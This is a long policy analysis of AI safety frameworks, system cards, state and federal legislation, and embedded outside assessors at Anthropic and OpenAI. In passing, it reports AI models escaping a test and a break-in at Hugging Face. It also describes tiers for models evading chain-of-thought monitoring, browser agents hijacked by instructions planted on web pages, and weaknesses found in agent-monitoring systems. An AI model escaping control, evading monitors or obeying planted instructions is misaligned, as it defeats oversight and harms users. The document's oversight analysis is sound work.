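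A customer who hears that California makes Anthropic follow its safety framework could easily think this means the Responsible Scaling Policy, when the law applies to a different document. The customer would be falsely reassured, and the law would make that reassurance more convincing. Still, keeping two documents may protect the more ambitious one. If every line of the Responsible Scaling Policy could have led to a fine, Anthropic's lawyers would probably have shortened it, and outsiders would have had less to hold the company to.

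Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Gallagher cites, sees the looseness of SB 53 as a strength because AI changes too quickly for legislators to settle on the right tests. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical rules but denies that companies are the only alternative. In American accounting, an independent board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. No equivalent exists for AI, and an auditor who checked a company against a loose framework would only confirm that the company had followed it.

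### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026, over a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded to Fortune (2026) that its own wording was "ambiguous". According to Gallagher, OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure that kind of independence.

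In May OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which now serves as its framework under California law. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model. OpenAI describes three risk tiers of rising capability for every danger except manipulation, which it thinks monitoring after release may handle better.

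In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the finished model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards assigned a tier for any of the four dangers. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said it was "totally up to" companies "to choose what the rules are", provided they then followed them. OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance and pointed to its Preparedness Framework.

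How much the omission matters depends on the danger. For cyberattacks, tier 3 is worded almost the same as the Critical threshold in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had announced that Astra met that threshold, so a careful reader could work out the tier. There was no tier to assign for manipulation.

Loss of control is the serious gap. A model belongs in tier 2 if it can match a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its chain of thought. It belongs in tier 3 if it outperforms the best experts on most such tasks and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. The Preparedness Framework tracks AI that speeds up its own improvement but, according to the Midas Project, has no assessment for loss of control. Readers therefore had no rating for this danger, only weeks after OpenAI's models had escaped from a test.

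It is less clear whether the omission was illegal. OpenAI committed to estimating risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. It promised to publish details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting", and never plainly promised to announce a tier for each model. But it also wrote that it reviews the tiers for each danger before deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI has a reasonable defence if it did this review privately and did not publish the results. If it never placed the models in tiers, it would have to argue that doing so was not practicable for three releases in a row.

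The state has not said which of these it believes. Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) concerns the attack on Hugging Face, though it also mentions that Bonta is monitoring the industry's compliance with state law. He called the matter "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). He has announced no action over the tiers. OpenAI could owe at most $3 million if a court counted each release as one violation.

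The episode supports both sides of the argument about publication. A small nonprofit could accuse OpenAI of breaking a rule only because OpenAI had published it. But the attorney general's formal investigation followed a break-in, and he might have opened it even if the company had never published a framework. He also served his subpoena within about a day of the White House accord, so that promise of self-policing did not deter him.

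### Federal bills and preemption

Congress could override the state laws, which is called preemption. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws, then dropped it. That December Trump created a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that had them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, it did not propose a federal requirement to have a safety framework. If Congress had agreed, frameworks in the United States would have become voluntary again.

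In April the administration briefly considered stricter regulation. Anthropic had limited the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software flaws by itself, and Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, spoke of releasing future models only after they had been "proven safe". But in June Trump issued an order merely inviting companies to give the government early access to their models.

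Members of Congress have proposed firmer rules. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On 23 July, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, model cards, incident reports and independent audits. The bill would set uniform national standards, intended to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

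The audits would make the FRONTIER Act stronger than SB 53 on the point critics of self-written rules care about most. But no AI bill had reached the House floor by 17 September, although 11 had cleared committee over the summer (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, Commerce Committee members from both parties were negotiating their own bill, and OpenAI was the most supportive company (Gold and Wu, 2026, *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*).

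The accord did not end the effort, as Senator Maria Cantwell had put forward her own framework by 9 October. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that any federal law must override state laws because complying with many different rules is costly and confusing.

### What the sequence of events can show

Company frameworks became available to every legislature at the same time, so researchers have no state or country without them to use as a comparison. Peltzman faced the same difficulty when studying national car standards. The frameworks came first, then a veto, then milder laws. That order fits both the view that frameworks delayed AI law and the view that they shaped it.

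Company safety frameworks clearly shaped what legislators required, and the content of the laws is better evidence of this than their timing. All nine sets of rules that CSIS compared, from SB 1047 to the EU code, call for a written safety framework, a risk assessment, measures to reduce risk and some form of publication. CSIS attributes the similarity to "coevolution", because the same few companies and many of the same experts advised on most of these texts. OpenAI and Anthropic later wrote new documents to fit the laws, so the laws also influenced the companies.

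It is much harder to show that company frameworks stopped legislators from requiring more. California dropped compulsory outside evaluation and Illinois kept it, although legislators in both states could read the same frameworks, so frameworks alone do not prevent stricter rules. The accounts of what happened in California and New York mention lobbying, but not legislators who felt reassured. Experiments have found that voluntary programmes reduce officials' support for regulation, so some legislators may have felt reassured without saying so. In the statements collected here, however, no legislator cites the frameworks as a reason for requiring less.

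In Washington, other explanations for the delay are stronger. The administration sees regulation as a handicap in competition with China. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the delay to a lack of consensus and to Trump's opposition. That month, technology executives were asking for regulation, and neither Trump nor Congress hurried to act, as the title of PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) suggests. If politicians were holding back mainly because the companies had reassured them, they should have moved faster once the companies began to sound alarmed.

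Frameworks may have mattered most by making a mild law easy to pass. In an invented example, the risk is 0.30 without a law, 0.25 with a mild one and 0.15 with a strict one. Without frameworks to copy, legislators have a 20 per cent chance of passing the strict law and otherwise pass nothing, so the expected risk is 0.27. With frameworks to copy, they have a 70 per cent chance of passing the mild law and no chance of passing the strict one, so the expected risk falls slightly, to 0.265. But if the strict law had a 25 per cent chance without frameworks, the expected risk without them would be 0.2625, and the frameworks would slightly increase the risk.

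## Are users, customers and courts reassured by a written policy?

Most people who use an AI product will probably never open its maker's safety framework and will at most learn that it exists. They still have to decide how far to trust the product, and some may one day sit on a jury in a case about it. Nobody seems to have measured how users react to safety frameworks, but researchers have studied reactions to privacy policies, website seals of approval and employers' anti-discrimination policies.

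### What people think a privacy policy promises

A website's owner uses a privacy policy to explain what information it collects about visitors and what it does with it. A site still has a privacy policy if the owner writes in it that all of this information is sold to advertisers.

Many Americans wrongly believe that a site with a privacy policy will not share their information with other companies without their permission. In 2015 the Annenberg School for Communication at the University of Pennsylvania asked internet users whether this was true, and 63 per cent of those who gave a definite answer said yes. *Persistent Misperceptions* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2018) compares this result with five others going back to 2003, in which between 54 and 73 per cent made a similar mistake.

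Those percentages leave out people who were unsure. Including them lowers the 2015 figure to about 58 per cent. The lowest of the six results came from a 2014 survey by Pew, a polling organisation, which asked whether a posted policy ensures that a company keeps everything it collects confidential. *Internet Privacy Public Opinion* (2014), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, reports that 52 per cent of users got that question wrong, even though it described a very strong promise.

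The share of wrong answers fell slowly, from 73 per cent in 2009 to 65 per cent in 2012 and 63 per cent in 2015, when Annenberg used almost the same wording each time. In 2018 nearly 60 per cent of Americans either believed the false statement or did not know, according to the ACLU of Florida, a civil liberties group. Turow told Pew Research Center that many people look at the label and do not read the policies. He and his colleagues cite an estimate that reading every policy one meets online would take 25 days a year.

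People who misread the label were also more likely to agree that existing laws and company practices gave reasonable protection. In 2009, 62 per cent of them agreed, compared with 44 per cent of people who knew what a privacy policy was. In 2012 the figures were 62 and 40 per cent. Trusting people may be more likely to give both answers, so the label need not have caused the difference. If it did cause all of it, teaching everyone the right answer in 2009 would have cut overall agreement from about 57 to 44 per cent. That drop of about 13 points is a plausible upper limit on the false reassurance the label created. It covers only opinions, and Annenberg did not test whether mistaken people gave away more information or complained less to their representatives.

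Even if every sentence in a privacy policy is accurate, it can mislead people who read only its name. Turow and colleagues therefore wanted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to reserve the name "privacy policy" for sites that do not share data without permission. Other sites would have to use a title such as "what we do with your information". Some names for AI safety documents carry a similar risk, as Christiano conceded about the word "responsible" in "responsible scaling policy". But almost everyone who uses the internet has seen a link to a privacy policy. Probably far fewer people have heard of a safety framework, so its name can mislead fewer people.

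### Why untrustworthy websites bought trust seals

In the late 1990s some websites began to display seals from private organisations that vouched for them. The best known was TRUSTe. Its founding companies preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening, and in 1999 the FTC endorsed such schemes as an alternative to comprehensive rules. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) tells this history and tests whether sites with a seal deserved more trust than sites without one.

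Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software signed up to each website with a new email address and counted the junk mail that followed. It also installed the programs the sites offered and checked for spyware. Among about half a million popular sites, 5.4 per cent of those with TRUSTe's seal failed the tests, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without it. Elaborate sites have more ways to fail and may be more likely to have a seal, so Edelman repeated the comparison using only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and those with the seal still did worse.

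Economists call the cause adverse selection, which happens when an offer mainly attracts the people it was least meant for. Suppose a seal costs $5,000 a year and the certifier barely checks applicants. A famous shop wouldn't buy it, because customers already trust the shop and the seal would add only $1,000 in sales. A site that installs spyware would buy it, because visitors would otherwise be wary and the site would gain $20,000.

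A seal is evidence that a site is trustworthy only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, about 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with about 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy sites. Visitors who felt safer because of the seal were therefore drawing the wrong conclusion, though the danger was still modest because almost 95 per cent of the sites with the seal were trustworthy.

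TRUSTe made the seal easy to get. At first it required only that a site have a privacy policy. Later it relied mainly on companies' descriptions of their own practices, and it charged members up to $7,999 a year. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. In ten years it had revoked two certificates. Edelman found that none of the 28 members in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 members in January 2006. He had to judge former members by their later behaviour, so the trend is less certain than the main result. The trend fits his explanation that the seal kept its value because reputable early members gave it a good name and users were slow to notice the change.

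TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes condemned sites unfairly, but admitted that its own programme would "err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy". It added that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer members and that a database error had put a third on its list. The objection about privacy is fair, because a site can send hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. But a visitor who sees a trust badge is likely to care about spyware too.

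A competing seal from BBBOnLine had stricter entry requirements, and only three of its 287 sites failed. Edelman took this as a sign that proper checks prevent adverse selection. The numbers are too small to confirm this, and among sites with forms or downloads his estimate pointed slightly the other way. BBBOnLine also had a backlog of applicants and later stopped accepting new ones.

Any voluntary certificate that is easy to obtain can cause adverse selection among AI companies, but the frameworks that California requires of the largest developers do not carry this risk. A business that buys from any AI supplier with a framework, without reading it, checks only that a document exists, as TRUSTe did at first.

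### Complaints against a company with the right policies

A seal or a policy may also affect how people judge later evidence against a company. Kaiser, Major and colleagues (2013) studied this in *Presumed Fair*, using employers' "diversity structures", meaning policies, training and awards that signal a commitment to treating women and minorities well. In six experiments, participants judged a company's fairness or a claim of discrimination against it. Only some of them had first learned that the company had a diversity structure.

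In one experiment, male students read the records of ten men and ten women at a company. The women were as well qualified as the men on average but earned 81 per cent as much. The students then rated on a ten-point scale whether the company discriminated by sex. Those who had read only general company information gave an average of 8.5, while those who had also read about its diversity policy and training gave 6.9. Both groups remembered that the women earned less, so students who read about the policy had noticed the same evidence but found it less damning.

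The table lists the experiments by size. The effect is the difference between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, and it favoured the company in every experiment.

| Participants | Diversity structure | What they judged | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 245 white adults | Written statement | How fairly the company treated minorities | 0.21 |
| 150 white adults | Written statement | Whether a black employee's complaint was valid | 0.39 |
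| 66 white men | Training for managers | Whether to support women suing over biased hiring | 0.49 |
| 61 white men | Magazine award | Whether a real lawsuit against Novartis was valid | 0.75 |
| 53 white managers | Measures at their own workplace | Whether a black employee's complaint was legitimate | 0.79 |
| 39 white male students | Written statement and training | Whether the company discriminated by sex | 0.92 |

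The effect was larger in smaller experiments. This pattern often means that small studies have exaggerated a result, because a small study reaches statistical significance only when its measured effect happens to be large. Differences in what participants were judging may explain some of the pattern, but the true effects are probably closer to those at the top of the table.

The largest experiment is also somewhat encouraging. Participants saw figures showing that the company had promoted whites and minorities equally, figures showing that it had promoted 28 per cent of whites and 10 per cent of minorities, or no figures. The promotion figures changed their ratings by 1.4 points on a seven-point scale, and the diversity statement by only 0.3. When each group was analysed separately, the statement had a statistically significant effect only among people who had seen no figures. People may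 rely on a policy mostly when they lack better evidence.

*It's fair for us* (Brady, Kaiser and colleagues, 2015) reports three further experiments in which diversity structures also made women slower to see sexism, so the effect extends to people whom discrimination could harm. Kaiser and colleagues thought the effect might reverse if people assumed that a company had adopted its policies after being sued.

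An engineer who accuses an AI company of ignoring a dangerous test result is in a similar position to the employees in these experiments. Listeners may find the accusation harder to believe if they know that the company has a respected safety framework. Kaiser and colleagues found that participants also liked a complainant less when the company had a diversity statement, which could discourage people from speaking up.

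### Judges who accept a policy without examining it

The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that American judges had come to treat employers' policies as evidence that the employers obeyed the law, even though judges have legal training and hear from lawyers paid to point out a policy's flaws. Under the theory in *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011), companies responded to vague civil rights laws by creating grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies, managers came to equate these with compliance, and judges eventually adopted the managers' view.

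*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) examined whether judges' deference to employers' policies affected who won discrimination cases. The researchers had law students read 1,024 federal discrimination opinions from the first 35 years after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and record each instance of deference, meaning that a judge counted a policy in the employer's favour without seriously asking whether it worked.

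In one case they describe, from 2000, a woman said her supervisor had harassed her. Her employer's policy told her to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she was accusing, and did not protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged these defects but still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

Deference became more common. In the district courts, where cases begin, it appeared in 20 to 30 per cent of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s and in more than 35 per cent by 1999. The researchers estimated that each policy a judge accepted without examining it cut the employee's odds of winning anything by about two-thirds, which would reduce an even chance to one in four. An unexamined policy therefore helped the employer almost as much as one the judge had examined and found adequate, which would have reduced the chance to 23 per cent.

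Judges might decide for the employer on other grounds and then mention the policy to support the ruling. Krieger and colleagues say they cannot rule this out, but doubt that it is the whole explanation. The link was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, and it held when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge. Neither check addresses the possibility that employers with elaborate policies discriminate less and so face weaker claims. Krieger and colleagues cite research suggesting that many common policies achieve little, while those that make someone accountable for meeting targets do better.

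A written policy could also help the employee. In 1986 a power company told a court that it had refused to promote a woman because of its rule against employing relatives. The judge read the rule, saw that her promotion would not have broken it, noted that the company had often ignored it for men whose wives worked there, and ruled for her. Across the sample, employees did far better when judges examined a policy and found it inadequate. A published AI safety framework could likewise help either the company or the person suing it, depending on whether the judge compares the text with what the company did.

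### Labels and certificates on AI

Experiments on AI labels have found weaker effects than the research on privacy policies might suggest. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and to choose how much of it to let a financial adviser invest. One group had a human adviser and the other three had an AI. Of those three, one was told nothing about the AI's quality, one read that TÜV, an organisation known in Germany for inspecting cars, had certified it, and one read that a mathematical proof guaranteed that it worked correctly.

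| Adviser | Trust, out of 5 | Average sum invested |
|---|---|---|
| AI with no assurance | 3.16 | €51,700 |
| AI with a certificate | 3.06 | €54,500 |
| AI with a mathematical proof | 3.04 | €56,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,700 |

The differences among the three AI advisers could easily be due to chance. Investment was about 0.14 standard deviations higher with the proof. The researchers had planned the experiment to detect considerably larger effects, so a small increase in reliance remains possible. The money was imaginary, and participants also read a disclaimer, for example that the certificate did not guarantee that the AI worked correctly. Companies that advertise a certificate are unlikely to give such a warning equal prominence.

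The one clear effect of reading about the proof was that people felt more confident they understood the adviser, at 3.30 out of 5 compared with 2.95 for people who had no assurance. The researchers did not test whether these people understood it any better. Later, telling participants that the investment had made or lost money changed their trust much more than any assurance had.

Other results are mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), an interview study about AI labels, mentions one experiment in which labels raised trust and another in which they did not. One possible reason, discussed by Tausch and colleagues, is that a label helps a product people are unsure about but adds nothing to one they already trust. If so, a certificate would do more for an unknown AI company than for OpenAI or Google.

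The wording of an assurance can change how people feel about a product without changing what they would do with it. In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) gave 478 people guidelines that described AI in cars as either "trustworthy" or "reliable". The two groups' judgments of three driving scenarios did not differ significantly, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology more benevolent and easier to use. Every participant saw one of the two words, so the experiment does not show how either compares with no label.

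A system card can also disclose a model's faults, but an experiment with 2,610 people suggests that this may not make users much more careful. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants used an AI system that flattered them. Some saw a label warning that it was sycophantic or describing how this could affect them. The labels lowered their trust in the system's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations and made them slightly less inclined to use it again, but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A survey that finds users less trusting after a company publishes its model's faults would therefore be poor evidence that they had started to check its answers.

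### What is missing for frameworks and system cards

No study seems to have measured whether a safety framework makes users more or less cautious. There also seem to be no reliable figures on who reads system cards, or on how business customers use them to choose a supplier. Researchers have looked more closely at what companies write. In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) analysed 75 safety documents from three AI companies. They concluded that the companies present themselves as responsible stewards while spreading responsibility across users and governments and leaving it unclear who is accountable. Such language may well reassure people, but the researchers did not test it on readers.

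A large employer could run the missing experiment cheaply. It would give some staff a model's system card, tell others only that the supplier publishes one, and tell a third group nothing, then plant mistakes in the model's answers and count how many each group caught. If the people who knew only that the card existed caught the fewest, that would be direct evidence of false reassurance. If those who had read it caught the most, the employer would know the card was worth handing out.

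### The states' case against OpenAI

Courts may soon have to consider what an AI company led its users to believe. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of eight more states followed on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

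OpenAI's Preparedness Framework mostly leaves harms like those from conversations about suicide to other policies. A parent who heard that OpenAI had a safety framework and assumed it covered such conversations would be making the same kind of mistake as people who think a privacy policy keeps their data private.

If the states prove their case, they will have shown that OpenAI gave a false picture of its product. That would not establish how many parents supervised their children less because of it, which is harder to determine. OpenAI's assurances did not stop nine states from suing it. OpenAI will probably rely on its protections in its defence. Judges could treat their existence as a sign of care, as many did with grievance procedures, or ask for evidence that the protections work.

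## Do system cards replace independent research or prompt it?

Most users leave system cards to researchers and journalists. The same card can make some researchers less vigilant and others more. One who reads in Heron's card that the company has already tested Heron's hacking ability might skip her own test. Another might notice that part of the company's case relies on a survey of a few employees, and ask to see the questions.

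### How a company's document can set the agenda

Samadi (2026), in *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, argued that a safety framework determines which evidence a company gathers, whom it authorises to interpret the results, and which parts of the reasoning the public can later judge. Anyone who starts from the framework therefore starts with the company's list of dangers. But Samadi, like Christiano, thought a framework also helps outsiders press the company, because they can ask for the capability report or the review of safeguards behind a release. Samadi compared the texts and did not study how anyone reacted to them.

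The company also decides which outside results appear in its card. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, that it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant" (*Indicator Survey Responses*, 2025). A reader who sees outside results in a card may conclude that independent testers have covered the subject, without knowing which of their findings the company left out.

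Nobody seems to have measured how much of the press coverage of a new model comes from its system card, but reporters do not always depend on company documents. In September 2026 Axios based a story about misbehaving models on incidents that OpenAI had disclosed, but in November AP (2026) led with METR's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Two stories are too few to represent all the coverage, but the second suggests that reporters will use an outsider's number when they have one.

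### Errors and overstatements that outsiders have found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In the first review, METR (2025) examined the company's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, meaning that the models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation, and Anthropic revised its report several times as a result.

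In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and earlier METR research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

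METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the fact that, in the months since release, nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated research in an important field. It would probably have disagreed based on the original report's evidence alone. Someone who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have missed the problem, which could matter a great deal when Anthropic uses the same method on a stronger model.

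Anthropic's next report, in August, had a subtler problem. The public version stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain: its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

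The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two. METR could discover this only because Anthropic had let it read the private version. A definite claim gives outsiders something to check, but they often need the company's evidence to check it.

A single published figure can prompt independent research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used a figure Anthropic had published about its work in the second quarter of 2026 to build his own model of how much AI was helping the company's researchers. Some of his colleagues, he noted, disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion, and they could not have had that argument if Anthropic had published nothing.

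These cases are good evidence that company documents influence what independent researchers study. They are weaker evidence that the documents increase the amount of research, because METR's staff would have been studying something else if Anthropic had not published its reports. In every case except Kwa's analysis, the company had invited the review, and a company with more to hide could publish a similar report without inviting one.

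### What companies leave out

Researchers can avoid the company's agenda by writing their own list of questions. The Cambridge-led AI Agent Index does this for AI agents, systems that do tasks such as booking travel or filling in forms. Its researchers looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 leading agents, using information public by the end of 2025 and what developers told them. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that 25 of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no data from third-party testing. Only four agents had a published system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

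Many of the other agents run on models that do have system cards. Leon Staufer, who led the research, said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by describing the underlying model and disclose little about the agent built on it. But an agent can fail in ways that a test of the model would miss. In 2025 security researchers found that someone could take over an AI browser by planting instructions on a web page it visited. Even an accurate card for the underlying model would falsely reassure a business that assumed it also covered the browser.

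Browser agents were also the ones developers published least about. The researchers found no public information for 64 per cent of their safety questions about browser agents, compared with 43 per cent for chat agents, which usually act less independently. Staufer called the contrast between plentiful information on abilities and scarce information on safety "a weaker form of safety washing". The index measures disclosure, so some of these developers may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private.

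The index complicates the idea that publication attracts scrutiny, because its researchers focused on what companies had not published. They could do this because they had chosen their questions in advance. A researcher who started from the four agent system cards and checked them for mistakes would have learned nothing about the other 26 agents.

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models uses the same approach for the companies that build the underlying models. For its Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025, it compared each company's disclosures with a fixed list of indicators. One of them, in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, covers where training data comes from and lists seven possible answers, including public datasets, licensed data and text written by other models. The definitions are precise. For example, a company that trains a model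 on machine-written answers ranked by people has to count both the machine's contribution and the people's. A system card can run to hundreds of pages without answering a question like this, and a reader without such a list may not notice.

### The terms for assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside testers have usually received a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. It called for embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised embedded assessors in September 2026.

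On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving such access to METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some safety evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions. Six METR staff have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk team. Anthropic encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto METR's reports, but can require METR to remove information in a few categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

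OpenAI divided the work among four organisations, each with a narrower task. The table gives the main terms.

| Assessor | Host | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto; redactions in categories agreed in advance |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI may ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
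| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results | OpenAI's general terms on redaction and delay |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well the company's own alignment tests work | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI; redactions on request |

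OpenAI can ask any of the four to delay publication. It has also restricted what they may learn from its staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking substantively with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. It can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the system for monitoring models had been switched off for a week, Apollo could not report it unless OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found other evidence. Apollo could still tell readers that OpenAI had refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

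Transluce will have access to a handful of OpenAI's models for six weeks, starting in early December. Its staff may read the models' raw chains of thought and ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what it got, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* concedes that the arrangement "is not comparable" to an employee's access.

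Critics made the same complaint. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of them could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thought it fell short of what chief executive Sam Altman had promised on 12 September and that Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

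### Are embedded assessors a check or a comfort?

METR's first long report from inside Anthropic shows some of what such assessors can achieve. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from August to October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on tasks with clear instructions, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

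Most readers cannot check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the assessors found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. The work had begun two months before Anthropic announced the new terms, and the company could redact anything not already public. The new categories are narrower, but they still include details of how models are built, so they could cover some of the same evidence.

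Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check partway through. METR had meant to find out how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. A regulator might want this information, and METR could not require Anthropic to provide it. But METR told the public that the check had been dropped, which an employee could not normally have done.

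Gyges (2026) makes the most forceful case against relying on METR in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a newsletter essay written after Anthropic made its promise. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could take back any authority it gives METR. METR acknowledges the ties, and it shares a research centre with employees of AI companies. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had turned down a job offer there, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment for the assessment, but noted that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions.

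Gyges is right that the assessors have little authority. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The essay is less persuasive when it treats weak authority as no check at all, because assessors with modest powers can still find faults. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's list of publications. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, found weaknesses in OpenAI's equivalent system.

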